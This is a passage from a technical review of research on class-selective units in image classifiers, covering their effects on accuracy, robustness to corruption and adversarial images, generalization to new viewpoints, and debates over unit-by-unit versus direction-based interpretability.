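*X* and *Y* are tables of the two layers' activations, with one row per image and one column per unit, and with each unit's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the layers' activations match except for a rotation and an overall change of scale.

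In six networks, module 4 was very similar to module 7 and to the output layer during the first few epochs, but the similarity then became low. The other pairs of modules showed the same pattern. Later in training, module 4 was most similar to module 5 and least similar to module 7, as expected if each layer transforms its input.

The researchers used CKA to measure the similarity between layers, which was high at about the time of the burst. They inferred linearity from this similarity, but CKA does not measure linearity. A network could process its input very nonlinearly in the first few layers and then copy the result forward, and its layers would still be similar. It is also conjecture that later layers use the early class distinctions and receive them through skip connections. All the networks in the study were ResNets, so there is no comparison with a network that lacks skip connections.

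The deletion results only partly fit this account. If the network's first decisions depended mainly on selective units in the early and middle modules, deleting those units should have done more damage than deleting random ones, at least for an epoch or two. Instead, it did less damage. Other units might have duplicated the selective ones, or class information might have been spread over units with a lower selectivity index.

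In Robinson (2025), neurons whose responses matched specialized brain recordings could emerge even in layers without a nonlinear activation function. Whether they emerged depended on how the network was trained, not strictly on its architecture. This gives some independent support for the idea that specialization does not require nonlinear processing, but the support is indirect because matching brain recordings is a different property from class selectivity.

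### Why an early penalty helped on Tiny ImageNet

The ImageNet result seems to contradict the earlier finding that penalizing selectivity from the first epoch made ResNet18 about two points more accurate on Tiny ImageNet, but the experiments differed in many ways.

| | Leavitt and Morcos | Ranadive and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet18 | ResNet-50 |
| Classes | 200 | 1,000 |
| Training images per class | 450 | about 1,280 |
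| Layers penalized | All hidden layers | Modules 4 to 6 |
| Best or main α | −1 (best) | −20 (main) |
| Weight updates per epoch | about 22 | about 5,000 |
| Average images per class in a batch | about 20 | about 0.26 |

Penalty strength explains much of the conflict. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain had disappeared by an α of −3, and stronger penalties were harmful. On ImageNet, an early penalty of −1 had little or no effect, and the harm began somewhere between −1 and −5. Both studies found that a strong penalty from the start is harmful and a weak one is not, so they disagree only on whether a weak one helps.

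Network size is a less likely explanation. Ranadive and colleagues write that the earlier work did not go beyond ResNet18, but the published version of that work, by Leavitt and Morcos, includes ResNet-50, which also improved on Tiny ImageNet.

Leavitt and Morcos also tried increasing the penalty gradually over the first five epochs, and ResNet18 improved much as it had under a constant penalty. If early suppression had been holding the network back, the gradual increase should have produced a larger gain. But five epochs on Tiny ImageNet are only about 110 weight updates, while a single ImageNet epoch is 5,000. ResNet18's entire training took about 2,000 updates, less than half of ResNet-50's first epoch, so "early" and "late" may not mean the same thing in the two experiments.

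The batches may also matter. If the ImageNet experiments calculated the index on each training batch, as Leavitt and Morcos did, most classes had no image in a batch of 256, and most of the others had just one. The "class mean" was then usually the response to a single image, and the penalty pushed units to respond similarly to all images, regardless of class. That could easily hinder an untrained network, but it would not explain why the same penalty was harmless after one epoch.

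The gain is still unexplained. If it comes from regularization in general rather than lower selectivity, it should be smaller on ImageNet, which has more training images per class and so less overfitting to prevent.

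## Selectivity on corrupted, adversarial and unfamiliar images

The experiments so far measured generalization as accuracy on new pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Classifiers may also encounter blurred or noisy photographs, pictures altered to fool them, and familiar objects seen from unfamiliar angles. Networks trained to have less class selectivity classify blurred or noisy pictures more accurately, while networks trained to have more are more accurate on pictures altered to fool them. For unfamiliar angles, a different property of the units seems to matter more than selectivity.

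### Blur, noise and other natural corruptions

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used their selectivity regularizer to train networks with more or less class selectivity than usual, then tested them on corrupted images. They trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. The test sets, Tiny ImageNetC and CIFAR10C, contain images of the same classes with 15 and 19 kinds of corruption respectively, such as noise, blur and contrast changes, each at five levels of severity.

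Averaged over all corruptions and severities, ResNet18's accuracy rose 3.5 points, from 13.5% with ordinary training to 17% with an α of −2, the best setting. Random guessing among the 200 classes would give 0.5%. On clean images, where accuracy was much higher to begin with, penalizing selectivity added at most 2 points.

A network that classifies clean images better may do better on corrupted ones without being more robust. To allow for this, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. For the ordinary ResNet18, which classifies 51.6% of clean images correctly, the ratio is about 26%. The penalized network classifies at most 53.6% correctly, so its ratio is at least 32%. The benefit of lower selectivity also remained after this correction in the other two networks, and in ResNet20 it grew.

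Penalizing selectivity helped ResNet18 on all 15 kinds of corruption, ResNet50 on 14 of 15 and ResNet20 on 14 of 19. The earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, reports gains on every kind of corruption for ResNet18 and ResNet20, but on only 12 of 15 and 15 of 19 after correcting for clean accuracy. Rewarding selectivity barely changed ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images up to an α of 1 and lowered it beyond that, while ResNet20's accuracy fell more.

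Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading class information over many units dilutes the effect of a corruption. Noise that raises some units' activations and lowers others' would then largely cancel out in their sum, but a change in brightness that raised every unit's activation would not.

They also ran the reverse experiment with AugMix, a training method that shows the network randomly altered versions of each picture and penalizes it for giving inconsistent answers. AugMix lowered average selectivity about as much as an α of −0.1 or −0.2 does. The researchers conclude that selectivity and robustness to corruption each affect the other. However, AugMix also changes much else about what a network learns, so the altered pictures could have lowered selectivity directly rather than by making the network more robust.

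### Adversarial changes

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a particular network misclassify it. Adversarial images test a network's worst-case performance, while natural corruptions test its average performance on damaged images.

A rough calculation illustrates the difference between random noise and an adversarial attack. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. Suppose that raising any of these numbers by one step changes a class score by the same small amount, upwards for some numbers and downwards for others. If each number changes by one step in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 111 times that amount, the square root of 12,288. An attacker who knows the right direction for every number can move the score by 12,288 times the amount.

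The researchers used two attacks that have full access to the network's weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out, for every number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss. It then changes all of the numbers at once by the same amount, ε:

altered picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each step and keeping every pixel value within a fixed distance of its original. The researchers used steps of 0.0001 and a limit of 16/255.

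Under very weak attacks, the networks with the best clean accuracy tended to do best. As the attacks grew stronger, the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy. This happened with both attacks in ResNet18 and ResNet50. In ResNet20, the two most selective networks fitted the pattern less well, probably because the reward for selectivity had already lowered their clean accuracy so much. Leavitt and Morcos show the accuracies under attack only as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

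The PGD attack may also have been mild. The researchers used 40 steps when they analysed its effect on the hidden layers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 40 steps of 0.0001 can change a value by at most 0.004, or about one brightness level out of 255, so the attack could not have reached its limit of 16 levels. The advantage of selective networks might shrink against an attack that reached this limit.

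A network can also appear robust because its gradients lead the attacker away from alterations that would fool it. To check for this, the researchers created adversarial images using networks with ordinary selectivity and tested the other networks on them. At high attack strengths, the more selective networks again did better than the less selective ones, so misleading gradients cannot fully explain their advantage.

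Adversarial training with PGD, a standard defence against adversarial attacks, raised average class selectivity in ResNet18 and ResNet20, and stronger attacks during training raised it further. The trend was clear only when dead units, which adversarial training made more common, were excluded.

Changing selectivity made no difference to accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers had selected because networks misclassify them. Leavitt and Morcos tested ResNet18 and ResNet50 on 2,957 of these photographs, from the 74 classes ImageNet-A shares with Tiny ImageNet. Each network's accuracy was similar at every α.

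### The proposed role of dimensionality

Leavitt and Morcos looked inside the networks to find out why one kind of robustness falls when the other rises. Their main candidate explanation is dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a layer's activations vary from image to image. If three units always rise and fall together, their activations vary along a single direction, so their dimensionality is 1.

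The researchers measured dimensionality using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They counted how many directions together accounted for 95% of the variation and divided by the total number of dimensions. If a layer of 100 units needs 20 directions, the result is 0.2. They also subtracted each clean picture's activations from those of its corrupted or attacked version and applied the same method to the differences.

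In the first nine layers of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20, networks with less selectivity had higher dimensionality. Corruptions and attacks also changed their activations in more directions. In early layers, attacks increased dimensionality much more than natural corruptions did. The results were similar with other thresholds and with a measure that allows for curved patterns of activation.

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that low selectivity gives an attacker a larger "attack surface" because the network can be pushed in more directions. But this higher dimensionality can't be harmful in itself, because natural corruptions also change unselective networks in more directions, and those networks withstand corruption better than selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that attacks change the network in the directions that carry class information, while natural corruptions often don't. They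 did not measure this directly or vary dimensionality independently of selectivity.

They also measured how easily small changes to a picture alter each unit's activation. For each unit, they calculated the size of the gradient of its activation with respect to the pixels of each picture, then divided the standard deviation of these sizes across pictures by their mean. The result is 0 if a unit's gradients for four pictures all have size 1, and about 1.7 if the sizes are 4, 0, 0 and 0. This variation was greater in selective networks, so an attacker who can alter a unit's activation on one picture may be unable to do so on the next. Activations in unselective networks were easier to alter on average.

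Likewise, the more selective the network, the less its output changed when the pixels changed slightly. This measure can be misleading, because halving all of a network's class scores would halve their sensitivity to the pixels without changing any answer.

Another explanation is that penalized units are active more often. Adding a constant before ReLU lowers a unit's selectivity index, but also keeps the unit active for images that would otherwise have silenced it. A silent ReLU unit has a gradient of zero, so small changes to the image don't affect its output, while an active unit passes them on. The constant could therefore make units' outputs easier to change and add directions of variation, even if the units lost no class information. Testing networks trained with the d-prime penalty, which a constant cannot satisfy, would help distinguish the two explanations.

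### Familiar objects in unseen views

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022), Madan, Henry and colleagues changed the view of the object, which corruptions and attacks leave the same. In their example, a network is trained on one model of car seen only from the front and another seen only from the side. It then has to recognize the first car from the side, a combination that was not in its training images.

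The researchers trained networks to identify both the category and the viewpoint. For each dataset, they held out some combinations of category and viewpoint for testing, so that each category and each viewpoint was missing exactly one combination. They trained networks on a growing share of the remaining combinations while keeping the total number of training images fixed.

| Dataset | Categories | Viewpoints | Training pictures | Test pictures of unseen combinations |
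|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M, photographs of toy vehicles | 6 | 6 angles | 70,000 | 8,000 |
| Biased-Cars, computer-generated street scenes | 5 | 5 ranges of angle | 3,400 | 800 |
| MNIST-Position, digits | 9 | 9 positions | 54,000 | 8,000 |
| MNIST-Scale, digits | 9 | 9 sizes | 54,000 | 8,000 |

Networks trained on more combinations did much better on unseen ones, although they had fewer pictures of each combination. Their accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat because the training pictures were more varied. The networks that were worse with new views would therefore have scored higher on an ordinary accuracy test.

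Madan and colleagues also compared two designs. The shared design used one set of convolutional layers for both tasks and split into two branches only at the end, while the separate design gave each task its own network. The shared design did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate design was far more accurate on unseen ones. This held for five types of convolutional network, including ResNet-18 and DenseNet. Network size did not explain the result, because on Biased-Cars a separate design easily outperformed an enlarged shared design with eight times as many units.

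To look for a cause in the units, the researchers recorded each unit's average activation for every combination of category and viewpoint, and rescaled these averages so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. They calculated selectivity for category using the usual formula, comparing the unit's preferred category with the rest. Its invariance to viewpoint depends on how much its response to the preferred category changes between viewpoints:

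invariance = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

If a unit is more selective for category than for viewpoint, its specialization score is √(category selectivity × viewpoint invariance). For other units, the score is √(viewpoint selectivity × category invariance).

Suppose a unit's responses to its preferred car range from 0.8 to 1 across five viewpoints, with an average of 0.9, and its average response to other cars is 0.3. Its selectivity is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, its invariance is 0.8, and its specialization score is 0.63. A second unit responds at 1 to the same car from the front and at 0 to everything else, so it would not help in recognizing the car from the side. Its selectivity is 1, but its invariance is 0, so its specialization score is 0.

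The median specialization score of units in the last convolutional layer rose with the number of combinations in the training data. Both this score and accuracy on unseen combinations were higher in separate networks than in shared ones. In shared networks, about half of the units specialized in category and half in viewpoint. The researchers suggest that sharing hampers specialization because the same layers have to preserve the information for both tasks.

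On Biased-Cars, invariance differed much more between the networks than selectivity did, so the evidence is stronger for invariance than for selectivity. The scores are also computed from responses to all combinations, including the unseen ones. A unit that responds to a car in the same way from an unseen angle as from a familiar one has already generalized, so we should expect some correlation with accuracy. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that networks might generalize in other ways.

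### Three ways to encourage invariant units

If invariant units help, training that produces more of them should improve accuracy on unseen combinations. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested this on digits, toy vehicles, computer-generated cars and household objects under different lighting. After ordinary training on only a few combinations, ResNet-18 was 20 to 70 percentage points less accurate on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

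Their simplest method was to train for longer. Researchers normally stop when accuracy on familiar combinations levels off, but accuracy on unseen ones often continued to rise slowly after that point. They also tuned batch normalization's momentum, which controls how quickly its running averages follow the latest batches. On the computer-generated cars, this made accuracy on unseen combinations steadier and higher.

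The remaining method targets invariance directly. During training, the network receives pairs of pictures from the same category, and the loss includes the distance between their activations in the last ReLU layer:

loss = classification loss + λ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two sets of activations, and λ is the weight of the added term. On the household objects, this raised accuracy on unseen combinations by about 20 percentage points.

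All three methods tended to make units more selective for category and more invariant to viewing conditions. When a method had this effect, accuracy on unseen combinations improved in most trials. Longer training and different batch normalization can change many other properties of a network, so the gains from these two methods are weak evidence that the changes in the units improved accuracy.

The invariance loss comes closer to a direct test, but it acts on the whole layer. Rotating all the activations would not change the distance between *h*₁ and *h*₂, so a network can satisfy the loss with invariant directions that don't line up with single units. Reducing the differences within a category while the classification loss keeps the categories apart also tends to raise selectivity. The improvement shows that invariance in the layer is useful, but not that single units have to provide it.

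### Which new orientations networks can handle

Invariance learned from some objects may carry over to others. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (2021), Cooper, Harari and colleagues trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 different aeroplanes, using 4,000 pictures of each. The networks were shown 10 to 40 of the objects from every angle, and the rest only within a limited range of orientations. The final version, from 2025, covers ResNet18, DenseNet121, the brain-inspired CORnet-S and a vision transformer.

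The more objects a network had seen from every angle, the better it recognized the other objects in new orientations. But it improved mainly on views that looked like a familiar view rotated within the plane of the picture. The networks also recognized objects after small rotations in depth and in some views with a familiar outline, such as an aeroplane from behind instead of from the front. On other new views of the same kind of object, accuracy was at or below the chance level of 2%. A simple formula based on these three kinds of similarity predicted which orientations a network would recognize, with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition.

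Cooper and colleagues then compared how strongly units near the output responded to an object in familiar orientations, *f*, and in new ones, *n*:

invariance = 1 − |*n* − *f*| / (*n* + *f*)

A unit with average responses of 0.8 and 0.6 has an invariance score of 0.86. Networks with higher average invariance recognized partly seen objects more accurately in new orientations. Invariance for these objects was usually within about 0.1 of invariance for the fully seen ones.

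The average includes only cases where both responses exceed a high threshold, to keep out noise. It therefore leaves out units that respond strongly in familiar orientations but stop responding in new ones, which are the clearest failures of invariance. Among the remaining cases, steadier responses correlate with better network performance.

Cooper and colleagues propose that units learn to detect features, such as the shape of a wing, and become invariant through training on fully seen objects, which are shown from every angle. These units then help the network recognize partly seen objects with the same features, without extra training. This requires units that respond to several objects. A unit that responded to only one of the 50 aeroplanes would have perfect class selectivity, but what it learned from that aeroplane would not help the network recognize the others. The account therefore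 relies on feature selectivity combined with invariance, and high class selectivity could even hinder generalization.

In the dissertation *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, Madan (2024) concludes from this line of work that the variety of the training data, besides dataset size and network design, strongly affects generalization to new conditions, because varied data leads networks to develop invariant representations.

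### Why the results on new views fit with the deletion experiments

The studies of new views associate selective units with better performance, while the deletion experiments found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy. Both can be true because the former compare whole networks and the latter compare units within one network. A network with many selective and invariant units might recognize unseen combinations well, yet lose little accuracy if any one of those units is deleted.

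Madan and colleagues also use a different measure from the deletion experiments. They subtract a unit's lowest average response, which removes any constant response that would lower the unit's score on the ordinary index. They then combine selectivity with invariance, so a unit that is highly selective from only one angle scores low. The deletion experiments ranked units by selectivity alone and would have placed such a unit near the top.

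The results on new views also come from the last layers before the output. Ranadive and colleagues found that these were the only layers where deleting the most selective units first did more damage than deleting units at random.

The studies of new views found invariant units in networks that generalize well to new views. They do not show that those networks rely on the units or needed to learn them, because none of the studies deleted the units or changed their selectivity while keeping everything else the same. The regularizer experiments changed selectivity directly, but they tested the networks on corrupted, adversarial and naturally difficult images, not on unseen combinations of object and view.

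### Units with a single meaning

More recently, researchers have often studied whether a unit is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one coherent concept, which may or may not be a class. A monosemantic unit, such as a wheel detector, need not be highly class-selective. The regularizer experiments linked class selectivity to better performance under attack and worse performance on noisy images, but those results can't be used to predict whether more monosemantic units would make a network more robust.

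*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, reports that researchers have not settled whether to encourage or discourage single-meaning neurons. It cites one study in which reducing them improved performance and another in which they were associated with greater model capacity. Experiments on toy models suggest that adding neurons to each layer gives more of them a single meaning but requires more computation. This debate concerns general performance, and its findings may not apply to altered images.

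Single-meaning units are also hard to measure in image models. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) examined vision transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100) and used those classes as the possible concepts. The researchers note that this may miss neurons that respond to a texture or part found in many classes, and they suggest repeating the test with a measure that doesn't depend on class labels.

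## What the findings imply for explaining networks unit by unit

Researchers have often explained networks by describing what individual units respond to and do, an approach known as neuron-centred interpretability. The experiments on class selectivity led to an argument against this approach. Units that respond mainly to one class are the easiest to describe, so explanations tend to focus on them. But a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much deleting it lowers overall accuracy, and training can remove much of a network's selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Describing only the selective units may therefore give the wrong idea of how the network works.

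In 2018, Morcos and colleagues wrote that methods based on highly selective units, or on finding the image that most activates a unit, "may be misleading". In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos extended the warning to single-unit methods in general and proposed a standard for testing explanations of networks.

### Why a clear description can mislead

Leavitt and Morcos complain that researchers rely on untested intuitions, and that intuitions about simple systems often fail in systems with many dimensions. Their example is the bell curve. A random number from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 will probably be close to zero. But a point with 1,000 such numbers as its coordinates will be about √1,000, or 32, from the centre, and hardly ever closer than 29. Such points form a thin shell with practically nothing in the middle.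 A layer of 1,000 units also has 1,000 dimensions, and Leavitt and Morcos think the difficulty of picturing them all is a strong reason people fall back on single units.

A striking picture of what excites a unit may lead people to assume that the picture is typical of what the unit responds to, that the unit handles a clearly defined part of the task, or that the rest of the network works the same way.

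The picture can be atypical even if the method works correctly. Suppose a unit responds to random noise, like the static on an untuned television. A method that calculates the unit's ideal picture may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. As with the bell curve, this happens because plain grey is at the centre of the distribution and real static is never close to it.

A unit with an obvious meaning may also have little effect. In 2017 researchers found a unit that tracked sentiment in a text-predicting network. Others later deleted it, and the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. But Leavitt and Morcos also cite a study in which deleting units selective for linguistic features did more damage than deleting less selective ones.

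Single-unit methods have been compared with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to the network's answer. In 2018 researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, and many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People probably found them convincing because outlines stand out to viewers. In one experiment, seeing saliency maps did not help people predict what a network would answer, and in another it helped only slightly.

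Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. They recommend that researchers study patterns of activity across many units and develop tools to make those patterns easier to grasp.

### What would count as evidence

They propose that researchers should state in advance what result would prove an explanation wrong. They illustrate this by gradually improving a claim about feature-selective units.

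The first version of the claim, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function, can't be tested because it is unclear what it would mean for them not to be the foundation. A slightly better version is that if feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective units. Researchers can check this, but finding such units proves little, since some might arise by chance or as a by-product of something else. The next version is that deleting the units will lower test accuracy, which is a claim about cause and effect.

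The strongest version of this test compares deleting single units that respond to curves with deleting a direction that represents curves but doesn't line up with any one unit. If networks depend on feature selectivity in single units, deleting the curve units should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, and deleting the most selective ones should lower it the most. If networks depend more on features that many units represent together, deleting the direction should lower accuracy more than deleting the units.

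Leavitt and Morcos also ask researchers to measure effects instead of relying on selected pictures, to compare results with a meaningful baseline, and to test whether an explanation helps the people it is meant for. They recommend being more suspicious of a result the more intuitive it feels. One study they praise found sets of units in an image-generating network that controlled whether windows or people appeared in its pictures.

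This is a much better standard than a gallery of pictures, but it favors directions over units. A single unit is itself a direction, so deleting the most damaging direction must do at least as much damage as deleting the most damaging unit. Suppose a picture of a curve raises one unit's activation by 3 and another's by 4, a combined signal of length 5. Deleting the second unit leaves a signal of 3, while deleting the direction in which the two rise together leaves nothing. If the whole signal were in one unit, that unit would be the most damaging direction, and the two deletions would do equal damage. The size of the directions' advantage is therefore more informative than whether they have one.

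The strongest version also predicts what should happen if feature selectivity is "necessary" for the best accuracy. But deletion can test only whether a network relies on something, not whether it needed to learn it, as Leavitt and Morcos argue elsewhere in the paper. Redundancy can also hide that reliance.

In the closest existing test on image classifiers, deleting units hurt performance on individual classes more than deleting random directions did. This shows that units are better than arbitrary directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. The proposed test requires directions that researchers have chosen because they represent a feature.

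### Where the argument goes beyond the evidence

The weakest step in Leavitt and Morcos's argument is that they take regularizer experiments that changed class selectivity as a reason to distrust the study of single-unit properties more broadly. Morcos and colleagues had noted that their results might extend to feature selectivity, since a class can count as a very abstract feature, but they had not measured feature selectivity.

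A unit that responds to a feature found equally in all classes, such as curved edges, has a class selectivity index close to 0, so a penalty on class selectivity does not push training to remove it. A network trained with the penalty could still have many units for curves, colours and textures, all easy to describe. Its good performance would not show that networks can classify well without such units.

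The difference between the two kinds of selectivity is smaller on ImageNet. Because there are 1,000 classes, a unit that detects wheels and fires for dozens of classes still has a high index, so the penalty would affect it almost as much as a unit that fires for only one. The finding that a late penalty does little harm on ImageNet may therefore apply to some visual features as well. We can still infer little from it about features that appear in most classes, which are probably common in early layers.

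It also doesn't follow that networks don't use class-selective units just because they don't need them. An engineer who wants to know why an ordinary network mistook a husky for a wolf has to examine that network, even if one trained with a penalty on selectivity classifies just as well.

The penalized network matters for a general theory of image classifiers because it is a counterexample to the claim that they must work through class-selective units. A method that explains networks by looking for such units might work on the ordinary network and find almost nothing in the penalized one, even though the two are equally accurate. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will be easy to explain unit by unit.

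Finally, many explanations are about one class or one picture, so average accuracy is the wrong test for them. An explanation of how the AlexNet trained on scenes recognizes bedrooms should mention its bed unit, even though deleting that unit barely changed overall accuracy. A unit with a large effect on overall accuracy might be less helpful. For example, deleting a unit with a constant output could lower accuracy a lot, but that output cannot explain why the network labeled one picture "bedroom" and another "kitchen".

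Unreliable detectors are also less of a problem when explaining a single classification. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet failed to respond to many pictures of Monarchs, so "this unit detects Monarchs" is a poor general description. But a researcher studying one photograph can check whether the unit was active, then delete it and see whether the classification changes, regardless of how the unit responds to other photographs.

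Even then, the explanation will usually involve more than one unit. For the VGG-16 trained on scenes, a reasonable start would be to say that the network recognizes ski resorts by combining units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It does not have a single ski resort unit.

### Units compared with other directions in image classifiers

These replies give reasons to study units, but they do not show that units are the best parts of a network to describe. A layer's activations can be broken up along any set of directions, just as a position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances along a city's slanting streets.

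The main reason to look for other directions is that some units are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

The usual explanation for units that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose two units represent three features, with activations of (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (0.7, 0.7) for boats. The first unit responds to both cats and boats, and the second to both cars and boats. The next layer can still detect cats by subtracting the second activation from the first and applying ReLU, which gives 1 for cats and 0 for the others. This fails if a picture contains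 both a cat and a car, because the activations become (1, 1), which looks like a strong response to a boat. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared the most important units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with the most important principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The components did better on completeness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does, and on interpretability, which is how well people can understand the explanation. The researchers measured completeness in two ways and tested interpretability in a user study.

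Part of this advantage is guaranteed, because principal component analysis chooses the directions that account for the most variation. No equally large set of units can account for more. If two units always rise and fall together by the same amount, one component captures all of their variation and either unit alone captures half. The method does not guarantee that the components will strongly affect the network's output or make sense to people, but Dey and colleagues found that they do both.

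Ranking directions by variance can miss one that matters for a single class, though. Suppose a direction has an activation of 10 for one picture in 1,000 and 0 for the rest. Its variance is only about 0.1. A direction that switches between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1, so it would rank far higher, even if the network needed the rare direction to recognize one of its classes. The highest-variance components may therefore describe a layer well overall but omit what someone needs to explain a particular answer. Dey and colleagues also limit their advice to networks like AlexNet.

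*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested two somewhat newer networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, both trained on ImageNet. The final version, from 2026, reports three online experiments with 481 participants, 392 of whom completed the study and passed the attention checks. The experiments compared 80 units from each network with directions from a learned "dictionary", a set of patterns that can be added together to approximate a layer's activations.

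To find the dictionary, they used non-negative matrix factorization:

*A* ≈ *ZD*ᵀ

*A* is a table of activations with one row per picture and one column per unit. Each column of *D* is a direction, and *Z* contains the strength of each direction in each picture. No entry in *D* or *Z* can be negative, so the method builds activations by adding directions and cannot use one to cancel another. This suits ReLU units, whose activations are never negative.

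The researchers matched each unit with one direction. They took the 300 pictures that activated the unit most strongly, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those pictures, and picked the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. If the unit mixed several patterns, this should have isolated a common one.

Each participant saw pictures for either units or directions. In each trial, nine pictures on the right strongly activated the unit or direction, and nine on the left did not. The participant then chose which of two new pictures belonged with those on the right. If the pictures on the right share a clear pattern, the choice should be easy. Guessing would be right half the time.

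| Experiment | Correct answers for units | Correct answers for dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with matched subjects | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The matched subjects were meant to correct a flaw in the original task, which other researchers had used before. If the pictures on the right all show birds and those on the left all show monkeys, a participant can choose the picture without a monkey, and the answer doesn't show whether they understood the pattern. For the later experiments, Colin and colleagues chose left-side pictures with the same subjects as those on the right, or related ones. The advantage of directions in ResNet50 grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. But when the researchers looked through the trials, they found that the correction had only partly worked.

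All three differences were statistically significant, and random guessing made them look smaller than they were. If people either recognized the pattern or guessed at random, they recognized it for about 52% of units and 70% of directions in the second experiment. Directions were clearly easier to interpret, but people could still make sense of many units.

The advantage of directions also increased with depth. People did significantly better on directions from later layers, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. So units did not become clearly easier to recognize in later layers, even though class selectivity usually rises with depth. A high selectivity index may therefore be weak evidence that people can see what the pictures that activate a unit most have in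 common.

A direction that people understand is of little use for explaining a network if it barely affects the network's output. Colin and colleagues estimated the importance of each unit or direction by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score. The directions were about as important as the units in ResNet50 and slightly more important in VGG16. This method estimates the effect of small changes rather than measuring the effect of deletion, so it does not settle the comparison that Leavitt and Morcos proposed.

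The choice between units and directions also changed which network seemed easier to understand. With units, there was no significant difference. With directions, ResNet50 did better than VGG16. Colin and colleagues think ResNet50 has more superposition, which makes its units look worse than the network really is. To check, they measured how closely each direction lined up with a single unit:

alignment = (√*p* − ‖*d*‖₁/‖*d*‖₂) / (√*p* − 1)

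Here *p* is the number of units in the layer, ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries, and ‖*d*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 for a direction along one unit and 0 for a direction spread evenly over all units. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 512 units, a direction spread evenly over 195 units would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over 166 would score 0.45.

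These scores suggest that neither network represents its patterns in single units, but that result is partly due to the method. It uses only ten directions to reproduce the activity of hundreds of units, so each direction has to cover many units. A larger dictionary might contain directions much closer to single units. This objection applies less to the difference between the networks, although their layers also differ in size.

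The task comes closer than a gallery of pictures to the standard that Leavitt and Morcos set, because people have to apply a pattern to a new picture and can be wrong. But they predict what activates a unit or direction, not what the network will output. The pictures on the right also come from the 150 that activate the unit or direction most, out of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. A unit could have a clear pattern among those 150 and still respond moderately to many other things. Precision has the same weakness as a measure of selectivity.

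### Language models have reopened the question

By 2023 many researchers had stopped trying to explain language models neuron by neuron. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that convert a model's activations into a larger set of features. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too soon. These groups use "neurons" to mean the hidden units in the model's fully connected blocks.

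Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and fixing only those neurons almost destroyed it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features had to be about the same size.

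Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the block's outputs, which add together the contributions of many neurons. Circuits built from those outputs had to be about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work better because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

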